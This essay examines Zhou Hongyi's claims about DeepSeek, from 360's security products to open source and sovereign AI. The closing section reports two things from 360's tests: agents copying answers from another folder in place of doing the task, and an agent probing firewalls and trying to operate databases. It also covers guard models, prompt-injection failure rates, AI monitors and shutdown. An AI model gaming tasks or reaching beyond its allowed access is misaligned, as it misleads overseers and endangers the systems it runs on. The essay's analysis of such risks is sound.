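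Zhou's remedy was "using AI to secure AI" (以模制模), with a separate security model guarding all three areas. Before the DeepSeek boom, 360 had already applied this slogan to its security model, which mainly helps to detect hackers, ransomware and software flaws. The model's third version came out in March 2024. By the end of that year, the company had tested or delivered the model at more than 50 large customers and over 500 smaller businesses, according to 三六零. Its 2025 products also included a "large-model guard" (大模型卫士), according to 中国证券报.

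A guard of this kind typically screens each request for signs of an attack before it reaches the main model, then checks the answer for secrets or harmful content. With an agent, the guard can also hold back a risky action until a person approves it. To address invented facts, Zhou recommended retrieval-augmented generation, which gives the model relevant documents to consult before it answers. This reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them, because the documents can be wrong and the model can misread them.

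There is good evidence that many organisations were installing these models carelessly. Qi An Xin (奇安信, 2025) reported in its February 2025 magazine that 88.9% of privately hosted large models were open to the internet without any login. Anyone who found them could use them, and possibly steal data or delete their files. Qi An Xin's chairman, Qi Xiangdong, said that most government bodies and businesses were "rather casual" about deployment, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek shakes West’s dominance over AI devt* (2025).

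Qi An Xin competes with 360 and had no reason to help its marketing, but it gains from the same fears. Its percentage came from a tool that scans the internet and cannot detect servers behind a company's firewall, so the real share of unprotected models among all private installations was probably lower. The figure also covers large models in general, not only DeepSeek's.

An open server is an ordinary security failure, like the DeepSeek database that Wiz found, and can be fixed with a password and a firewall. QiAnXin relayed a report that criminals were selling access to AI services for $30 a month, and that researchers had found 55 apparently stolen DeepSeek API keys in one group's system. Companies can limit that damage by replacing keys regularly and capping the spending on each one. Zhou was fair to say that traditional security could not deal with problems such as invented facts and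 harmful content, but much of the danger in early 2025 came from neglecting it.

On the knowledge base, Zhou warned that a model trained on critical documents might disclose everything it had learned. That is a real problem if the documents were used to train the model's weights, because the model cannot reliably reveal a fact to one user and withhold it from another. But most company chatbots look documents up when somebody asks a question, so the software can check whether that person is allowed to read a document before the model receives it. This check does not need a security model.

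Zhou has a stronger case on prompt injection, since a firewall cannot easily recognise a persuasive sentence. Tests relayed by 奇安信 found that DeepSeek's model failed 86% of prompt-injection attempts and produced offensive or harmful content in 68% of cases. The magazine doesn't name the testers or describe their methods, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. A white paper from 360, cited by 中国证券报, reports that a large public test of Chinese AI systems in 2025 found 281 vulnerabilities, of which more than 60% were specific to large models and the rest were of kinds found in any software.

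Whether 360's remedy works is much less clear. The annual report for 2024 lists an assessment by the research firm IDC and several certificates from a Chinese software testing centre. But these all predate R1's release, and IDC assessed security operations, the work of finding and handling attacks. They do not show how well 360 could stop someone manipulating a DeepSeek chatbot. 360 also helped to write an industry standard for evaluating security models, which makes a certificate based on that standard less independent.

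In a convincing test, testers who know how 360's guard works would attack the same DeepSeek installation with and without it, adapting their attacks as they go. The test would also count the legitimate requests that the guard blocked. If the guard is itself a language model, the same kind of text that fools R1 may fool it too. A second model still makes the attack harder, but it shouldn't be the only barrier between an agent and a company's payroll system.

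On its research platform, 360 Group forbids staff to send company data classified as Level 2 or higher to outside language models. They may use such data only in models labelled "Internal". Other companies could adopt a similar rule without buying anything, and R1's open weights make it easier to follow.

### Did DeepSeek help 360's business?

360 returned to profit in 2025 after a heavy loss the year before. In January 2026 it forecast a net profit of 213 million to 318 million yuan, which it attributed mainly to higher income from companies in which it holds large minority stakes. The final figure was 263 million yuan on revenue of 8.69 billion, up 9.4%, according to China Securities Journal (中国证券报). Without one-off items, the profit was only 35 million. Operating costs exceeded revenue by about 100 million yuan, so 360's main businesses were still losing money.

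Revenue from internet value-added services, which include paid memberships and AI products, grew by 41% to 1.95 billion yuan. The increase of about 570 million yuan was the largest of any business line. In *AI赋能全业务布局，安全龙头迎成长新拐点*, 连 (2026), an analyst at Bohai Securities, identified AI services as a fast-growing part of this category and described advertising as the company's foundation. Revenue from advertising and related services grew by 5% to 4.39 billion yuan. Security and other revenue rose by 12% to 1.45 billion yuan but was still about 18% below its 2023 level.

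360's recovery continued in the first half of 2026. It reported a profit of 216 million yuan, compared with a loss of 282 million a year earlier, and a 9% rise in revenue to 4.17 billion yuan. These figures are unaudited.

In the first quarter, income from 360's minority stakes came to 122 million yuan, more than its net profit of 109 million. But that income had been almost as high a year earlier, when 360 made a loss, so it doesn't explain the move into profit. Selling expenses fell by 222 million yuan and revenue rose by 147 million, which suggests that 360's own operations were improving.

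It is hard to say how much of this 360 owes to DeepSeek. R1 gave 360 a famous model without the cost of training one, and may have brought people to Nano AI who later paid for something else. But 360 does not report revenue from DeepSeek's models separately, and lower spending on sales probably did more for profits in early 2026 than any single model.

It is also unclear whether DeepSeek's models are still in Nano AI. 360's annual report from April 2025 lists them among the app's models. The summary of the next year's report, published in April 2026, mentions Nano AI and 360's own models but not DeepSeek. The summary doesn't mention any other outside developer's models either, so the omission doesn't show that 360 removed DeepSeek's. CoE lets 360 add or drop a supplier without changing the app users see, so DeepSeek could have become less important to Nano AI without any announcement.

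## What does Zhou Hongyi say DeepSeek means for Chinese AI and open source, and do the claims hold up?

On 25 February 2025, four weeks after 360's free offer, Zhou gave a lecture at Tsinghua University on the business opportunities created by DeepSeek. About 3,000 students and entrepreneurs attended in person or online, according to *周鸿祎受邀到清华授课 解读DeepSeek如何重塑全球AI格局* (古, 2025). Zhou said R1 had confirmed ten predictions he made before its release, including that models would become smaller and cheaper and that open models would catch up with closed ones. He returned to these themes in articles, videos and interviews until late 2026. His opinions usually suit 360, which sells products built on open models, but several are right.

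### Did R1 break the limits of scaling?

At Tsinghua, Zhou said that R1 and pretrained models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o were "not the same species". He said R1 had broken through the scaling law bottleneck and found the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most intellectual work.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Scaling laws describe how its prediction error falls as developers add computing power. In a simple version, the part of the error that training can remove is proportional to C^−b, where C is the amount of computing power. If b is 0.05, ten times as much computing power cuts that part by about 11%, and cutting it by another 11% takes another tenfold increase. Progress continues but becomes very expensive, and developers may also run out of good text.

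Zhou argued that reinforcement learning avoids both problems, because the model's own answers become new training material. This teaches it to plan, check its work and spend longer on hard questions.

DeepSeek's paper on R1 supports part of this. Reinforcement learning raised the score of an experimental version, R1-Zero, on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam from 15.6% to 71.0% without further pretraining. But it did not replace pretraining, because R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a very large model already pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. A much smaller Qwen model reached only 47.0% after large-scale reinforcement learning. The researchers concluded that going further might still require stronger base models.

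R1 wasn't the first model of its kind either. In September 2024, OpenAI had released o1, which also learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Zhou acknowledged this, but said that o1 cost money and had fewer users, and that OpenAI kept its methods secret. Those are good reasons to call R1 a milestone in spreading the technique, though not in discovering it.

Later evidence for Zhou's claim was mixed. Two days after the lecture, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which relied on much more pretraining but was still well behind the company's small reasoning models in mathematics. This seemed to support Zhou. In November 2025, however, Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind credited Gemini 3's large improvement to better pretraining and post-training, and said he saw no sign of a limit. Vinyals was promoting a Google product, but developers would be unlikely to keep paying for pretraining if it had stopped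 working.

李 (2025), in *DeepSeek引发的AI发展路径思考*, was more careful than Zhou and treated whether scaling had hit a ceiling as an open question. Zhou later made a more modest version of his claim, which has held up much better. In remarks reported by 环球网 in 2025, he said demand for computing was moving from pretraining to post-training and inference (answering users).

### Will open source win?

Zhou is a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body that meets each March alongside the national legislature. At the 2025 meetings he predicted that "open-source will triumph over closed-source systems", according to Pakistan Today's *DeepSeek, AI model a transformative approach to global innovation*.

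Zhou argued that when a company gives its model away, developers build products on it because it is free and they can change it. Some find faults or make it faster, and their improvements attract more developers. The company may earn little directly, but it gets help from engineers and academics it could never have hired. Zhou also said that countries without much money or expertise could use such a model as the basis for their own. At Tsinghua he had called DeepSeek's technology the "root technology" of global AI, and said it had ended China's "war of a hundred models", in which companies spent heavily building similar systems.

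Zhou believed in open source well before R1. DoNews reported in March 2024 that he planned to release 360's seven-billion-parameter model so that other Chinese models could handle texts of more than 200,000 characters. 360 published the model the following month. The company had already built much of its business on giving software away, so his enthusiasm for DeepSeek's approach was consistent with this record.

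Zhou overstated DeepSeek's role in July 2025 when he said it was the first to give a large model away. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, free for most commercial uses, and Alibaba released the first open Qwen model a month later. 360 also released its own model nine months before R1. Zhou could fairly have said that R1 was the first openly available model that many people considered a match for o1.

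Calling R1 "open source" is also generous. The Chinese policy paper *开源大模型DeepSeek 实现三个“首次”* (2025) explains that the standard the Open Source Initiative published in October 2024 requires a developer to provide the code, the model's parameters and information about its training data. DeepSeek released R1's weights and a detailed report but not its training data. Users can run and modify the model, but they can't rebuild it from scratch or find out exactly what it learned from.

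Whether open source is winning depends on the measure. In late 2026 the strongest public models were still closed ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best open-weight models, which were Chinese, were some months behind. Zhou prefers to compare usage, and in an October 2026 interview, TMTPost's *周鸿祎谈AI* (2026), he said Chinese models had overtaken American ones in usage and market share because they were open, and that open source would "absolutely" win. The usage claim is hard to check because nobody can count the copies that companies run on their own machines. But the choice between open and closed models had become a central question in the industry. Shao and Graylin (2026), in *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China*, asked whether it now mattered more than the rivalry between the US and China.

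Zhou was wrong that DeepSeek had ended the race to build models. In March 2025 the investor Kai-Fu Lee also expected the race to narrow, probably to DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance (*彭博社对话李开复*, 2025). But a year after R1's release, Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) described an "explosion" of new open models and developers. Shao and Graylin's examples of leading Chinese models include Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and neither company was among Lee's three.

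The claim is partly true for companies further behind. Lee's company, 01.AI, chose to build its business platform on DeepSeek, and Zhou told TMTPost that 360 would not compete on base models. R1 seems to have led some weaker competitors to stop competing on base models and stronger ones to release more.

### Did DeepSeek copy American models?

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies said DeepSeek had run organised campaigns since late 2024 to collect answers from Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models. They said distillation was at the core of how the six companies build models, and that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

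Distillation is a common technique, and 360's researchers used it to train small models on R1's answers, which DeepSeek's licence allows. But OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using their models' output to build competitors. The agencies allege that the Chinese companies hid what they were doing by using fraudulent accounts and sending requests through resellers that removed identifying details. They also allege that the companies used prompts designed to make a model reveal its hidden reasoning.

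American companies had made similar accusations before. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had together used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

China's commerce ministry called the September accusations groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a common and neutral technique, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning had not read the reports and attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to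 Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). None of the six companies answered The Next Web's questions.

The ministry's defence does not address the most serious part of the accusation. American companies may freely distil a Chinese model if its licence permits it, but that does not show that DeepSeek had permission to distil Claude or GPT. But the companies making the accusation hold most of the evidence and compete with DeepSeek. DeepSeek could help its case by publishing its training data, which it has not done.

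Zhou told TMTPost that Chinese models had advanced rapidly through "borrowing and distillation" together with some engineering breakthroughs. He did not say that DeepSeek had broken anyone's rules. Still, if open models have learned a lot from closed ones, their progress is weaker evidence that open development is better. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, argued in April 2026 that distilled models might lose their advantage as American companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

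The accusation also affects DeepSeek's reputation for low costs. The widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million comes from DeepSeek's paper on V3, the model underlying R1, and is based on about 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 each. DeepSeek said the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. The American agencies say it also leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. Even if the agencies are right, DeepSeek's engineers still trained and ran a large model efficiently, and other developers have been able to use the methods they published.

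### Were the American bans ignorant?

In his video of 6 February 2025, Zhou said American bans on DeepSeek showed ignorance of technology because an open model doesn't send data to China. According to Global Times, he relied on an article by Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI platform Hugging Face, who wrote that any company could download DeepSeek's model and run it without depending on a particular country or server.

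This is true of the downloaded weights. If a hospital in Ohio installs R1 on its own server, a doctor's question goes to that server, not to DeepSeek. But a doctor who types the same question into DeepSeek's app sends it to DeepSeek. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* points out that the company's privacy policy said it stored users' data in China under Chinese law, and that its terms of service also placed the service under Chinese law. That law requires companies to cooperate with the country's intelligence agencies.

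Zhou was answering an argument about DeepSeek's model, but the early bans were mainly about its app and online service. CSIS lists Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea among the governments that had blocked the app or banned it on official devices, and says NASA and the US Navy had told staff not to use DeepSeek. Keeping government employees off a service that stores their questions abroad is a reasonable precaution.

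His argument works better against the ban that the Department of Homeland Security published in October 2026. The order, first issued on 24 July, requires civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's technology and stop buying it. It also covers other companies' products developed with DeepSeek's models (EconoTimes, 2026, *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products*). An agency could therefore break the rule with a product that never contacts China. The order does not affect private computers or personal use (Udinmwen, 2026, *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*).

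The department cited a risk to sensitive information but did not specify the threats behind the decision, according to Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026). Even a local copy of a model can have weaknesses, or behaviour that its developer trained into it, that are hard to find by inspecting its weights. CSIS cites a Cisco test in which DeepSeek's model blocked none of the harmful prompts, while GPT-4o blocked 86%. An attacker might also use prompt injection to extract data from a local system without any help from DeepSeek. But these are reasons to test every model and limit what it can do, including American ones.

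### AI for everyone?

Zhou wrote in March 2025 that AI was "gradually becoming accessible to all", thanks to applications "such as DeepSeek-R1 and Nano AI Search". He expected individuals who owned their own models to become "super individuals", and smaller models to spread into cars, phones and robots. The article, *2025 a crucial year for AI applications* (Zhou, 2025), also promotes 360's security for large models.

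At Tsinghua he had gone further, saying that ordinary people in China already used AI more widely than Americans did, and that the AI they used was more advanced. He said DeepSeek had gained 100 million users in seven days without advertising. Global Times reported far fewer daily users, 22.15 million about 20 days after the app's launch, or at most about 1.6% of China's population. Many more people used R1 through other companies' apps, so the figure understates its reach, but it doesn't come close to showing that China was far ahead of the United States.

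That March, Zhou also warned that DeepSeek might widen the gap between people who know how to use AI and those who don't. The warning usefully tempers his optimism, but it is hard to reconcile with his Tsinghua lecture. There he praised R1 for understanding people without carefully written prompts, and a model that needs less skill should help beginners most.

Research supports both possibilities. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied more than 5,000 customer-service agents and found that an AI assistant raised productivity by 14% on average and by about a third among the least experienced. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis and colleagues) found that when small-business owners in Kenya were given an AI adviser, the stronger businesses improved and the weaker ones did worse. The customer-service assistant suggested replies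 to familiar problems, while the Kenyan owners had to choose what to ask and which advice to follow. General chatbots like DeepSeek's are closer to the Kenyan adviser, so Zhou's worry is reasonable, and free access alone won't solve it.

Average monthly downloads of DeepSeek's app fell 72%, from 81.1 million in the first quarter of 2025 to 22.6 million in the second, according to the research firm QuestMobile. Zhou said in July that this didn't matter, because DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was pursuing AGI and other companies were hosting the models.

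Zhou was largely right about the figures. Downloads measure new installations, not continued use, and the first quarter included the exceptional weeks after R1's release. Download figures also exclude people who used DeepSeek's models through other services, including 360's. Liang's remarks fit Zhou's description. In an interview quoted by Xinmin Weekly (2025), Liang said it was probably impossible to find a commercial reason for open-ended research, and compared such research to a family buying a piano because it could afford one and had people eager to play.

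But a company can care about research and still need users, who bring in money and show where a model fails. By October 2026 DeepSeek said that a single cluster of its machines was processing 155 trillion tokens a day, or about 1.8 billion a second, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek announces open-sourcing inference framework DeepInfer to reduce compute costs, energy consumption* (2026). DeepSeek clearly had not left serving its models to others. Zhou had another reason to be relaxed about the decline, because 360 gained when people switched from DeepSeek's app to apps like 360's.

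### From open source to sovereign AI

DeepSeek announced the 155 trillion figure on 20 October 2026, when it released DeepInfer, the inference framework it uses to run its models. An inference framework divides users' requests among many chips and keeps them busy, so a better one lets the same machines answer more questions. DeepInfer runs on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. DeepSeek said it hoped to lower costs and energy use, and to help organisations run models on private or public clouds, according to 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek 宣布将内部推理框架 DeepInfer 开源*.

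Three days later Zhou gave the release a more political meaning, telling a reporter that it showed technological confidence and, more importantly, the need for "sovereign AI", according to The Paper's *周鸿祎谈DeepSeek开源* (2026). He defined this as AI that its users control, at five levels: countries, institutions, companies, individuals and families, and devices. Many companies, he said, rent their AI from a supplier that can raise the price or change the service at any time. He compared this to building on a water tap that somebody else controls. The risk is greater when agents do the work, because the supplier may then also hold the knowledge the agents accumulate.

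Zhou announced in the same remarks that 360 had built a "sovereign AI operating system" and that some government bodies and companies were already using it. The system manages computing power, models, company documents and agents, keeps data on the customer's network and requires a person to approve critical actions. Caijing's *周鸿祎谈DeepSeek开源* (2026) carries almost the same text with a notice describing it as corporate publicity. Neither article names a customer or gives any results.

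The underlying argument is sound, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep using it if the developer raises prices, shuts down or falls under sanctions. DeepInfer should make this more practical, since downloaded weights are of little use to a business that can't afford to run them. But the company still needs chips, and someone has to supply improved models. Zhou told TMTPost that computing power was China's main bottleneck and suggested training on American hardware for now while using Chinese chips for inference. A customer could also become dependent on 360's operating system. That depends mainly on whether it can move its agents, records and documents to a competitor's software without rebuilding them, which neither article addresses.

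Both articles cite an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that sovereignty requirements could affect 30% to 40% of the world's AI spending by 2030, worth $500 billion to $600 billion. That suggests a large market, but "affect" could mean anything from buying a local system to changing where a cloud provider stores data. Zhou also expects American institutions to run Chinese open models privately. The October ban rules this out for civilian federal agencies but not for private companies.

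Sovereign AI is harder to reconcile with what Zhou said about safety nine days earlier. He told TMTPost that humans would certainly lose control of AI, and that only the scale of the harm was in doubt. He reasoned that developers reward models for reaching goals, so an agent with a strong enough goal may ignore the moral rules it learned in training, even if it isn't conscious. In 360's tests, agents that found the answers in another folder copied them instead of doing the task. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that 360 tried on its internal network, probed firewalls and tried to operate databases. Zhou did not expect catastrophic results yet, and he thought American companies were exaggerating some incidents to win regulation that would hold back their competitors.

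He proposes using other AI systems to monitor agents and keeping the power to shut them down, a remedy that 360 also sells. Local control can help, because a company that runs its own agents can inspect what they do and disconnect them without waiting for a supplier. But it doesn't make the agents any more trustworthy, and a small firm may be worse at supervising them than a large AI developer would be.

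It also doesn't restrain people who want to cause harm. Zhou warned that attackers could make a thousand copies of a competent AI hacker that never sleeps. Attackers who download an open model can remove its safeguards and run it where no supplier can see them or cut them off. Zhou complained that Americans talk about open source as if it were nuclear proliferation, and said that misuse by bad actors could be isolated. A company can isolate misuse on its own network, but DeepSeek can't do so for copies of its weights that other people have already downloaded.
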